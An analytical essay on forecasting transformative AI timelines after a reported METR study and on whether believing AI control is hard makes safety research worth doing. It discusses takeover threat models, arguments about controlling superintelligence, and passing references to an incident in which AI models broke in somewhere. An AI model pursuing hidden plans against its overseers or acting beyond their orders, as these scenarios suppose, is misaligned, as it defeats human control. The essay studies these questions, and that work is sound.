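The April 2026 figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which also moved the medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. In November, the group gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The range covers its members' different views.

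Only rows with the same milestone are directly comparable. But a company with a SAR would not need human programmers, so a SAR in 2027 implies an Automated Coder by then. Within about a year and a half, Lifland's median for automated programming therefore moved from 2030 to mid-2032, back to mid-2030, and then to 2027 or earlier.

Lifland's stated range in December 2025 was wide, with a 10% chance that the milestone would come by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. Eleven months later, his median for a harder milestone was close to the early end of that range. This can happen to a rational forecaster, but not often. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance should expect their later estimates to average 10%, or they should have started with a different number. Those estimates can therefore reach 50% at most one time in five. His change of mind is somewhat surprising, but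 not enough to show that his range was too narrow.

The group's model did worse. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In August, three months before the revision, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that better methods and evidence made them feel "somewhat more confident". If METR is right, the model was too confident that this speedup would come later.

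The model gave such a speed-up only a 4% chance, which is also a reason to doubt METR's estimate. Suppose the 4% was right, and that METR would report a speed-up 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. After METR's report, the chance that the speed-up was real would be only 20%. Anyone who now thinks it probable must either trust METR more than this or have doubted the 4% in the first place. Doubting the 4% is reasonable, since the authors had always said that they did not fully trust their model, but it leaves less reason to trust the model's next version.

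### Several methods with the same data

The November update uses several methods to estimate when a SAR will arrive:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Continuing the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Continuing the rise in productivity gained per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
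| Continuing the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Continuing the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of these results rely on Anthropic's test scores, its ratings of its own work or polls of its staff, so they support one another less than they seem to. If Anthropic's position is unusual, most of the dates are wrong in the same direction. The spread between February 2027 and mid-2028 therefore understates the uncertainty. The first result moves later if the model must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, because runs that fit both figures grow more slowly.

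The forecast for TED-AI also depends on an assumption about takeoff speed, which METR's study did not test. If the chance of a SAR in 2027 is 75% and the chance of TED-AI by the end of that year is 50%, then a SAR has a two-thirds chance of leading to TED-AI within the same year. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, writes that disagreements about superintelligence are mostly about this step, though he is undecided about it himself. People with long timelines often accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but expect it to need data from other fields that it can't get quickly. METR's findings are not evidence against that expectation.

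Davidson (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*. He takes METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is near, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. Someone who became equally more confident in both claims would be overconfident about the second.

### Slow forecasts have missed too

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on risks to humanity. Its superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting politics and economics, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. A single surprise can be bad luck, but events with a 2.3% chance should happen only about one time in 43.

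The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports an 80% median chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition is demanding, because AI has to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

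That shows a bias in benchmark forecasts, but the date of 2050 could still be right. A panellist may have expected test scores to rise slowly and also believe that test scores have little to do with running a business. If scores rise faster than expected, the panellist should revise the first belief but largely keep the second.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with several groups' predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since the things they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months. Todd says he also underestimated progress. This is useful evidence that forecasts have been biased towards slow progress, though 18 months of unusually fast progress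 will always favour those who predicted the fastest progress.

The result changes over a different period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a set of benchmark forecasts that were too high. Its author did not think forecasters as a group should change their views much because of it. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make the more aggressive forecasts. The article adds that two people can agree about future scores and still disagree about timelines, because one trusts benchmarks more. A good record of predicting benchmark scores is therefore limited evidence of skill at predicting takeoff.

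Forecasts from surveys of AI researchers can change a lot between surveys and with the wording of the question. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, to 2047. The 2023 median for the full automation of labour was 2116, and differences in wording can move an answer by 10 to 15 years. The AI Futures Project notes, for example, that people give different answers when asked how likely a milestone is by a certain year than when asked for the year in which it reaches a certain probability. If answers depend that much on the question, a narrow range around one of them understates the uncertainty.

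Some sceptical writing is far more certain than its evidence allows. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) found "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good proposed the idea, and concluded that people should become more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe. But people who expect a fast takeoff also expected no explosion before AI could do research, so its absence is little evidence for either side. The paper also cites the fall in yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But models were by then close to the maximum score, so gains had to shrink however fast the models improved.

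El Louadi's claim that people had invented every major new design of 2023–2025 was better supported, and it remains mostly true of the central ideas behind newer models. But El Louadi also said that if AI was starting to improve itself, each advance should need less human work. Within a year, Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing figures that suggest the need for human work is falling for some kinds of tasks.

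### How much should an opinion move?

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, presents a test of whether people update their beliefs rationally. If someone gives an event the probability *p*, their uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 50% and falls to zero when they are sure either way. For a rational forecaster, the expected squared change in belief equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

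Let *p* be a rational forecaster's belief today and *q* their belief tomorrow. If they expected their belief to move in a particular direction, they should move it today, so the average of *q* is *p*. The average of (*q* − *p*)² is then the average of *q*² minus *p*². This equals the average fall in uncertainty, which is *p*(1 − *p*) minus the average of *q*(1 − *q*).

Suppose someone's probability of AGI by 2030 falls from 0.5 to 0.2 after a disappointing year, then rises to 0.55 after an alarming report. The squared changes, 0.09 and 0.1225, add up to about 0.21. But their uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), falls by only 0.0025, from 0.25 to 0.2475. Changing a forecast this much while reducing uncertainty so little suggests overreaction.

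One such path proves little because the equality holds only on average. A rational forecaster might start at 0.5 and receive evidence that is equally likely to move them to 0.2 or 0.8. From 0.2, the next piece of evidence moves them to 0.55 one time in five and to 0.1125 the rest of the time. Their belief stays the same on average and they pass the test exactly, yet one time in ten they go from 0.5 to 0.2 to 0.55, the path that looked foolish. A researcher would need many forecasts on many separate questions to show overreaction.

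The AI forecasts of 2026 are a poor sample for judging overconfidence because they concern closely related events and the people making them read the same reports. Mother Jones describes the safety community as a small world and mentions that Cotra and Christiano are married. If forty members of that community revise their forecasts in the same direction after one report, their revisions are much closer to one observation than to forty.

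The test can also detect people who revise their forecasts too little. Suppose a forecaster goes from 50% to 95% in nine steps of five percentage points. The squared changes add up to 0.0225, while uncertainty falls by 0.2025, nine times as much. All nine revisions went the same way, so the forecaster probably should have moved sooner. Expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates over the past five years. Sarma and colleagues treat this agreement as further evidence for earlier dates, but it may also mean that many people kept underreacting.

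Mowshowitz thinks some people overreacted to METR's report by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts the probability of a SAR that year at somewhat under 50%. But he also says others should have changed their minds months earlier, when the companies were already describing the acceleration. He was surprised that so many people were surprised, including METR's own staff. Greenblatt, a well-informed forecaster, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

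Tadepalli thinks people drew conclusions too quickly, and he has become less comfortable with his own explainer, which largely endorsed METR's findings. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but not in the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that if experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. A company whose researchers become more productive also has a good reason to give them more chips, so he expects extra AI help and extra experimental compute to be about equally important causes of faster progress.

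He also doubts that AI speeds up Anthropic's staff as much as they say. He had assumed earlier that AI made each researcher seven times as fast. Under his model, a company with that speedup would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than its best AI. OpenAI's researchers would give up only 40% of their team or 30% of its compute to keep their best AI. Tadepalli estimates that this corresponds to each person working about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. He expects the true effect to be larger, but not by much.

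His remaining argument is that Google DeepMind has caught up by releasing newer Gemini models, even though its figures for research automation look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If better internal AI already determined which company leads, Google should have fallen further behind. This is moderate evidence at best, because a company can also catch up by spending more or hiring well, and nobody outside Google knows how its unreleased models compare.

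Tadepalli also finds it suspicious that people react much more strongly to evidence of speed than to evidence of delay. Some of this could be rational. When companies keep their strongest models and internal figures private, outsiders get evidence in large, infrequent pieces, and each piece can justify a big change. But evidence in either direction should count, so people who brought their dates forward by two years because of METR's report should have moved them back at least a little when OpenAI's figures showed a much smaller acceleration.

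### Mistakes inside the models

In June 2025 the pseudonymous physicist titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Among other things, it criticized the assumption that each doubling of METR's time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before, which had much of the weight in the original model. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite by then wherever it started.

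On this curve, an AI that can do 15-minute tasks would take about 34 months to reach tasks that take a working year. An AI that starts with tasks lasting a thousandth of a second, almost a million times shorter, would take only about ten months longer. The forecast therefore depends little on how capable AI is today, which is the main thing the curve was meant to extrapolate. titotal also objected that the curve fitted past data badly and that a widely shared chart did not show what the model calculated. In a thread started by tdko, one of the scenario's authors apologised for the chart, which showed a simplified version of the model.

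Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but he and his colleagues still defend a curve that bends upwards. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so the curve must bend upwards at some point if such an AI ever exists. This is a good argument, but it does not show that the bend has already begun or that 10% is the right amount.

The replacement model of December 2025 put fully automated programming three to five years later than its predecessor did. The change came mostly from a better treatment of how AI speeds up research, and less from new evidence about AI. When a modelling choice can move a date by that much, any one version's range is too narrow, because it covers uncertainty about the inputs but not about the equations.

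Lifland tries to allow for this. The original model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he used 2030 because he suspected the model had unknown mistakes. He later thought 2030 looked closer to correct. In December 2025 he again added time, moving the new model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032. If his November forecast is correct, that adjustment was in the wrong direction. Unknown mistakes are a reason to widen a range on both sides, but only sometimes a reason to move the median.

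Naam objects that the fast models extrapolate from tests instead of real work. He also estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than it is to produce an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would need to be only about 1.7 times as strong. The two estimates use different measures, neither of which is very reliable.

Even the gap Naam estimates, a factor of 5 to 10, might close soon. Closing it would take 2.3 to 3.3 doublings in the strength of the feedback. That is 14 to 20 months if the strength doubles every six months, or about 4.6 to 6.6 years if it doubles every two years. Naam's estimate is a good reason to doubt that an explosion has begun, but whether one could begin in 2028 depends more on how quickly the feedback is growing, which nobody has measured well.

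### Multiplying the stages

Sceptics sometimes list everything that has to happen before a takeover, give each step a probability and multiply. If there are four steps and each has a 50% chance, the result is about 6%. The calculation is right only if the steps are independent, or if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, AI systems run into few serious obstacles, and each of the four steps has a 90% chance of happening. In the other, the obstacles are severe, and each step has a 10% chance. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all four is half of 0.9⁴ plus half of 0.1⁴, or about 33%. That is more than five times the 6% we get by multiplying four separate 50% chances. The result is higher because early success is evidence about the later steps. If AI has automated all AI research, the obstacles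 were probably not severe, so the later steps are more likely too.

One step can also make the next less likely. Suppose a dangerous capability has a 50% chance of arriving next year and people have a 50% chance of failing to contain it. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance of both. But if the capability's arrival frightens governments into acting, the chance of failing to contain it might fall to 20%, which would make the chance of both only 10%. OpenAI's pauses after the attack on Hugging Face are an example of this kind of reaction, though they were short.

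The same problem affects estimates of time. Suppose a forecast has three stages, each uncertain by about six months. If the errors are independent, some cancel out and the total is uncertain by about ten months. If one wrong belief makes all three estimates too short, the errors add up and the total is uncertain by about 18 months. Forecasts that treat the errors as independent therefore tend to have ranges that are too narrow.

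### What AI researchers told interviewers

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected a gradual path, with AI first helping programmers, then doing parts of a project, then running whole projects. They disagreed about what would come next, with researchers at the leading companies taking explosive growth more seriously than academics did.

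This difference has at least two explanations, which the interviews can't separate. Company researchers can see unreleased models and know how much those models help. But people who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to join these companies, and many own shares in them.

The interviews are better evidence of why informed people disagree than of how many are on each side, so the 20 out of 25 should not be read as the view of the whole field. The interviewers invited 182 people, and only 14% took part. They found seven of the participants through papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", eight through relevant workshops, and ten through their own contacts and other participants' suggestions. People who consider the idea silly could have been missed by this search or declined the invitation.

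Of the 20 who gave a clear view on releases, half expected companies to withhold models that can do AI research, and only a fifth expected public release. If companies do withhold these models, outside forecasters will increasingly be judging last year's capabilities, and the next internal report may surprise those forecasters as much as METR's did.

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a METR pilot study from August 2025, looked at how people forecast this kind of acceleration. It began from the observation that, if trends held, AI agents might match human researchers on difficult months-long projects "in under a decade". Fifteen months later, METR's findings led Lifland and his colleagues to expect AI that could do all such projects within about a year. That is consistent with "under a decade", but few readers of the study would have planned for it.

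### Observations that would separate the two sides

Anthropic could easily settle some of the disagreement. It could ask its researchers OpenAI's question about what they would give up to keep their best AI. If AI makes them seven times as fast, they should be willing to lose nearly all their colleagues. If they would give up only 40% of the team, the twelvefold productivity they reported in Slack polls is a poor guide to what AI contributes. Anthropic could also tell an auditor whether its experimental compute has grown faster than usual, which would test Tadepalli's explanation.

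Other evidence will take months to arrive. If the fast view is right, companies with the strongest internal AI should start to pull ahead of the rest, and Google's recovery should prove temporary. The length of real tasks that agents finish 80% of the time should also grow about as quickly as it does on tests. If the slow view is right, several companies should stay close together, and the length of real tasks that agents finish that reliably should keep growing slowly.

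Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make people with long timelines reconsider. One is AI completing several-week software projects by itself, and the other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The second sign could therefore appear soon, at least by a company's own count. It would help to agree now on what counts as automated and who decides.

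Neither sign would settle how fast takeoff goes after research is automated. The most useful evidence on that is whether AI that gets much better at AI research also gets better at work with slow or unclear feedback, such as running a biology laboratory or managing a company. If it improves at such work soon afterwards, the forecasts for TED-AI become more credible. If it hardly improves even though AI research has sped up severalfold, people who expected a bottleneck outside AI research will have been right.

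Whether a SAR arrives by a given date is also evidence about which side is right. Suppose the fast side gives an 80% chance of a SAR by the end of 2028 and the slow side gives 15%. If none has arrived by then, the odds shift towards the slow side by a factor of 0.85/0.2, or just over four. If one has arrived, they shift towards the fast side by a factor of 0.8/0.15, or just over five.

A deliberate slowdown would spoil this test. The November forecast assumes no substantial slowdown, but its authors are calling for one, and OpenAI has already paused some of its training. If companies stop for a year and no SAR appears, both sides could claim they were right. Forecasters can reduce the problem by stating in advance how long a pause would delay each milestone, and by making predictions about the next three months as well as the next three years.

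## Does believing that control is hard make safety research more or less worth doing?

Some people who think AI will be hard to control conclude that safety research is the most urgent work in the world, while others conclude that it is pointless. Either conclusion can be reasonable, because the case for joining the research depends on how much one more person would change the outcome, and that may be a lot or a little however frightening the outcome is.

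Many charitable funders compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good a full solution would do. Tractability is how much an added unit of work improves the chance of solving the problem, and neglectedness is how little work others are doing. In the version that 80,000 Hours uses, the three multiply:

(good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

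The middle terms cancel, which leaves the good done per extra dollar. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase for a field that spends $100 million a year, but only 0.01% for one that spends $10 billion. Believing that control is hard mainly affects the estimate of tractability, which it can raise or lower.

### The S-curve

Suppose the chance of keeping control, *p*, follows an S-curve as people put in more effort. The first efforts hardly help because too much remains unsolved, and the last ones hardly help because success is already likely. The usual formula is

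*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

where *x* is the effort so far, counted from the point where the odds are even. Yudkowsky used this picture in a 2017 dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. The slope of the curve is *p*(1 − *p*), so an added unit of work is worth 0.25 when *p* is 50%, about 0.05 when it is 5% and about 0.01 when it is 99%.

Despair and complacency therefore weaken the case for research equally. Someone who gives humanity a 1% chance has as much reason to do an extra unit of work as someone who gives it 99%, and each has about 1/25 as much reason as someone who thinks the odds are even. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, put our odds near the middle in *Success without dignity*. He argued that people have a real chance of avoiding takeover even if the safety field hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries, and that extra effort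 is most valuable in this situation.

But "hard" can also mean that each step along the curve takes a lot of work. Two people may disagree about this even if they both estimate *p* at 50%. One may think a year's work by a good researcher moves *x* ten times as far as the other thinks it does.

### The case that control is easy

In 2023 the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose published the essay "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes (2023) quotes their main arguments in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. They argue that developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, reset a model's memory, and repeat an experiment as often as they like, while parents and teachers can influence a child's brain only from outside. Pope and Belrose also expected training to dismantle a model's secret plan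 to kill people, because the circuits behind the plan could do something more useful for the model's performance.

The point about experiments has held up. Anthropic could rerun the Mythos 5 incident with altered evidence, which nobody could do with a human burglar, though it did so only after the attack.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, objected that the argument fits language models but may not fit other designs. He noted that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it. If a future system kept learning while it worked, developers would be testing a slightly different system each time. Belrose replied that the argument covers any system whose insides developers can optimise directly.

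Pope's optimism is partly about takeoff. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, he won a $50,000 essay prize in 2023 for disputing the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which AI departs from human values as it suddenly becomes capable in many new fields. If such turns don't happen, safety methods that work on current models are more likely to work on later ones.

Byrnes' other objection is that people may not use an easy solution. Suppose researchers have a 95% chance of finding a method that works, but only a 30% chance that every important developer adopts it. The chance of success is about 29%. If each probability follows its own S-curve, a unit of work on the method is worth 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.3, or about 0.014, and a unit of work on adoption is worth 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.2. Someone who finds the technical problem easy would then have a strong reason to work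 on regulation.

Even a 1% risk can justify a lot of research, because so many lives are at stake. At *p* = 99%, a project that moved *x* by 0.01 would save, on average, about 800,000 of the eight billion people alive. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, discusses a blogger who puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6% and still urges readers to go into alignment.

### The case that control is nearly hopeless

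Yudkowsky wrote in April 2022 that humanity was not going to solve alignment and had almost no chance of surviving. He suggested that people try to help humanity die "with slightly more dignity", and measured dignity by the log odds of survival, the *x* of the S-curve. Doubling the odds earns one bit of dignity whether it raises the chance of survival from 1% to about 2% or from 50% to 67%, though the second increase is 17 times as large.

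Measuring progress in bits of log-odds of survival gives people an achievable goal when survival looks unattainable, but it does not make research as valuable when the chance of survival is 1% as when it is 50%. Yudkowsky recognized this, and said he had worked hardest when he thought the odds were closer to even.

His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for an international ban on building superintelligence. This follows from the model, since someone who thinks research can barely raise *p* should look for a way not to depend on it. MIRI had already announced in 2024 that it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research.

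*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, grants that AI takeover is plausible but disputes Yudkowsky's claim that it is more than 98% likely. The difference matters for people choosing what to work on, because an extra unit of research is worth about eight times as much if the chance of avoiding takeover is 20% instead of 2%.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further and argues that nobody can fully control a superintelligence. In one of his examples, a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop, and the better the car serves the passenger, the less control the passenger has. Literal obedience would mean stopping in the middle of the motorway. A better car waits for a safe place, and an even better one guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next services. The most capable car acts without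 waiting for orders.

He also compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine, because the system would have to avoid disaster for as long as it ran. A 1% chance of irreversible failure each year leaves a 37% chance of avoiding such a failure for a century. In a September 2025 interview, he said he began his research believing safe AI was possible, but lost that belief as he looked more closely.

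Yampolskiy's argument that nobody can guarantee control is more convincing than his argument that any attempt will probably fail. Most bridges stand, even though engineers can't guarantee that a bridge will never fall down. The yearly risk that Yampolskiy uses could also fall over time, and if it halved every year, the total risk would stay below 2%. He has argued that AI can become safer in proportion to the effort people put into safety work, even if it never becomes completely safe.

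### Not knowing how hard it is

Anthropic declined to pick one point on the curve. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out three scenarios with a different job for the company in each:

| Scenario | How hard control is | What Anthropic planned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are already largely sufficient | Help people benefit from AI sooner, and work on misuse and shifts in power |
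| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but enough focused work can prevent it | Find safe ways to train powerful AI and spread them |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people | Gather evidence of this and raise the alarm, so that institutions can prevent its development |

Anthropic expected research to matter most in the intermediate scenario. It also warned that the pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. For example, if a model has a 95% chance of passing its safety tests in an optimistic world and a 90% chance in a pessimistic one, a pass is only weak evidence that the world is optimistic. Anthropic said people should therefore assume they may be in a pessimistic world until they have enough evidence that they are not.

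That rule is harder to act on than to state, particularly for a company whose income depends on releasing models. Anthropic did not withdraw its reassuring first account of its models' break-ins until September 2026.

Uncertainty can restore much of the value that despair takes away. In the table below, the value of a unit of work is the average over the possible worlds:

| What someone believes about *p* | Overall chance of success | Value of a unit of work |
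|---|---|---|
| Certainly 1% | 1% | 0.010 |
| 90% likely to be 1%, 10% likely to be 50% | 6% | 0.034 |
| Certainly 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| Equally likely to be 1% or 99% | 50% | 0.010 |

The pessimist in the second row has more than three times as much reason to work on safety as the one in the first. About three quarters of the value of the second pessimist's work comes from the 10% chance that the problem is much easier than it looks.

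But the last two rows have the same overall chance of success, and research is worth 25 times as much in one as in the other. If *m* is the overall chance, the average value of research is *m*(1 − *m*) minus the variance of *p*. Someone who says "fifty-fifty" because they think control is either trivial or impossible has little reason to work on control methods, but a strong reason to find out which it is, because people could then decide whether to build the system at all. A person's stated probability of doom, the figure usually quoted, is therefore a poor guide to how valuable they should think research is.

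Funders have met the same difficulty with other research problems. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, gave the tractability factor a mathematical meaning for such cases. In a related article, Cotton-Barratt supposes that a problem gives way once people have spent some unknown amount on it, and that nobody knows even roughly how much. If the answer lies between *x* and *y*, and each doubling within that range is equally likely to contain it, the chance of success after spending *z* is

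log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*)

where *x* is now the smallest amount that could be enough. Suppose control will take somewhere between 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years. Each doubling of the total then adds about 7.5 percentage points, whether the field goes from 2,000 to 4,000 researcher-years or from 200,000 to 400,000. At 10,000 researcher-years, another hundred add about 0.11 points. At 100,000 they add a tenth as much, which is why neglected problems look attractive in this model.

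The model applies only when people know nothing about the structure of the problem. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have done almost nothing to get a COVID vaccine to billions of people, because distribution alone cost far more than that. The formula also assumes that the problem has a solution. If there is a 40% chance that control is impossible, every figure in the example falls by 40%.

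### Planning for the worlds where work matters

If most of the value comes from the luckier worlds, it seems sensible to plan for them. Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recommends this attitude in place of Yudkowsky's, which Ladish finds demotivating. In card games, a player's outs are the cards that could still save a losing hand. A good player who is behind assumes one will come and plays to take advantage of it.

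Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 90% chance that *p* is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. One project would double the odds of success if *p* is 1%, and another would double them if *p* is 50%. The first raises the overall chance of success by about 0.9 percentage points and the second by about 1.7, even though the second helps only in the less likely world. Averaging bits of dignity over the two worlds would wrongly rate the first project nine times as highly, because each project adds one bit in its own world and the first world is nine times as likely.

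Yudkowsky argued against a version of this approach in 2022. He expected people who adopt one convenient assumption to adopt another whenever they meet bad news. If a plan needs five independent assumptions, each with a 40% chance of being true, there is only about a 1% chance that all five are true. He added that desperate schemes take money and people away from better work and often do harm.

That is a good objection to pretending that the lucky world is the real one, but planners can weight a scheme's benefit by that world's true probability and count the harm it does in other worlds. Suppose a scheme raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points in a world with 10% probability and lowers it by half a point in all the others. Weighted by probability, the gain is 0.2 points and the loss is 0.45, so planners should drop the scheme. The second project above passes this test because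 it does no harm if the pessimist's main guess is right.

### Work that changes the problem

Some safety research also helps developers build stronger systems, which doesn't fit the S-curve's assumption that all work pushes in the same direction. Pope and Belrose see access to a network's insides as a reason for hope. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* is more pessimistic, replying that researchers are slow to understand what they find there and that this understanding might improve capability before it helps with alignment. Such work could move people along the curve while shortening the time they have left.

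The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who discussed the tension between autonomy and control on Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), wants governments to keep AI as a tool and prevent any system that is at once autonomous, general and smarter than people. If they did, nobody would need to know how to control a superintelligence, so an estimate of *p* for that task would have little bearing on the policy's value. The policy's success would depend on whether countries could agree to it and detect violations.

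A policy that raises the chance of controlling AI could also leave the wrong people in control of it. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that governments can reduce some AI risks by restricting access to the strongest models, but that wider access and more openness protect better against a few people gaining too much power.

### How much time is left

A project also has to finish before it is needed. Suppose the danger is equally likely to arrive in any month, given that it hasn't arrived already, and the median time left is *M* years. The chance that a project lasting *t* years finishes in time is 2^(−*t*/*M*):

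| Length of project | Median of 2 years left | Median of 10 years left |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 84% | 97% |
| 3 years | 35% | 81% |
| 10 years | 3% | 50% |

A fairer comparison is between one three-year project and six half-year projects done in a row, which take the same amount of work. With a median of two years left, a researcher would finish 3.4 of the six on average, so the three-year project has to be worth about 10 short ones to be the better choice. With a median of ten years, it has to be worth between 6 and 7. The threshold for a ten-year programme of basic research rises much more as the median falls from ten years to two, from about 28 short projects to about 164. Short deadlines are therefore a moderate reason to avoid three-year projects and a very strong one to avoid ten-year programmes.

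They also make delay more valuable. A guaranteed one-year pause would raise the three-year project's chance of finishing from 35% to 50% if the median is two years, but only from 81% to 87% if it is ten. The pause would also help every other unfinished project. But policy work has deadlines too. If the median is two years and there is no pause, a treaty that takes three years to negotiate also has a 35% chance of being finished in time.

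These calculations concern when the danger arrives, while takeoff speed affects what people can do just before then. With help from AI systems about as capable as they are, researchers might have years to work on safety in a slow takeoff, but only weeks in a fast one. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, warned in *The Checklist* that this period could end abruptly if AI-driven research turned into an intelligence explosion. Pessimists doubt that even a long period would be enough. A commenter on *The problem*, MIRI's statement of its case, agreed that gradual progress gives control research a better chance, but asked whether three years with near-human AI would change the conclusion.

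People who think little time is left sometimes argue that this makes their work matter more, because few others are preparing and AI takeover is more likely. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045. If the community working on these risks keeps growing by 10% to 25% a year, as it has in the past, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. It would also understand the problem better, but governments and other funders would probably be doing more by then, leaving less for the community to add.

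Forethought also estimates that a future without takeover would be 30% to 50% better in the 2035 world than in the 2027 one, largely because a slower transition makes extreme concentration of power less likely. Cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now may well achieve that larger cut in the 2027 world, but donors probably can't, because new organisations take time to hire people and spend large sums well. The estimates rest on judgement, but they show why a researcher might sensibly prepare for the 2027 world and a donor for the 2035 one, even if they have the same beliefs about takeoff.

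People who are unsure when advanced AI will arrive can look for work that is useful whether it comes soon or late. A commenter on the forum post *Broad timelines* expects projects aimed at short timelines to remain useful if there turns out to be more time, and expects projects aimed at long timelines to help less if there turns out to be less. The leader of the campaign group PauseAI US argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that an indefinite pause is worth seeking whatever the date, and that a plan that depends on every small change in the forecasts is probably too fragile. But the case for a pause depends on how hard control is. If Pope and Belrose are right about the 1%, a long pause would remove a small risk but delay better medicine and whatever else advanced AI could bring by years.

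## What do people in fact do when they come to believe control is out of reach?

Psychologists have long studied what people do when success looks unlikely, mostly in classrooms and health campaigns. In *Motivational Determinants of Risk-Taking Behavior* (1957), John Atkinson proposed that motivation depends on how likely people think success is, multiplied by how much they would value it, which is the core idea of expectancy-value theory. He added that people take more pride in succeeding at something hard. If *p* is the chance of success and the pride is worth 1 − *p*, motivation is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), a formula shared with the S-curve. Motivation then peaks at even odds and falls to zero when failure looks certain.

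But Atkinson's *p* is a person's chance of succeeding at their immediate task. A researcher may expect humanity to lose control of AI and still be confident of finishing a good paper on how language models deceive people. That confidence can be enough to keep them working for years.

*Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Kim Witte, 1992) sets out the extended parallel process model, a theory of how people respond to frightening messages. In this model, people first judge how serious the threat is. If it seems serious, they consider whether the recommended action works and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they act against the danger. Otherwise, they try to get rid of the fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or turning on whoever raised it.

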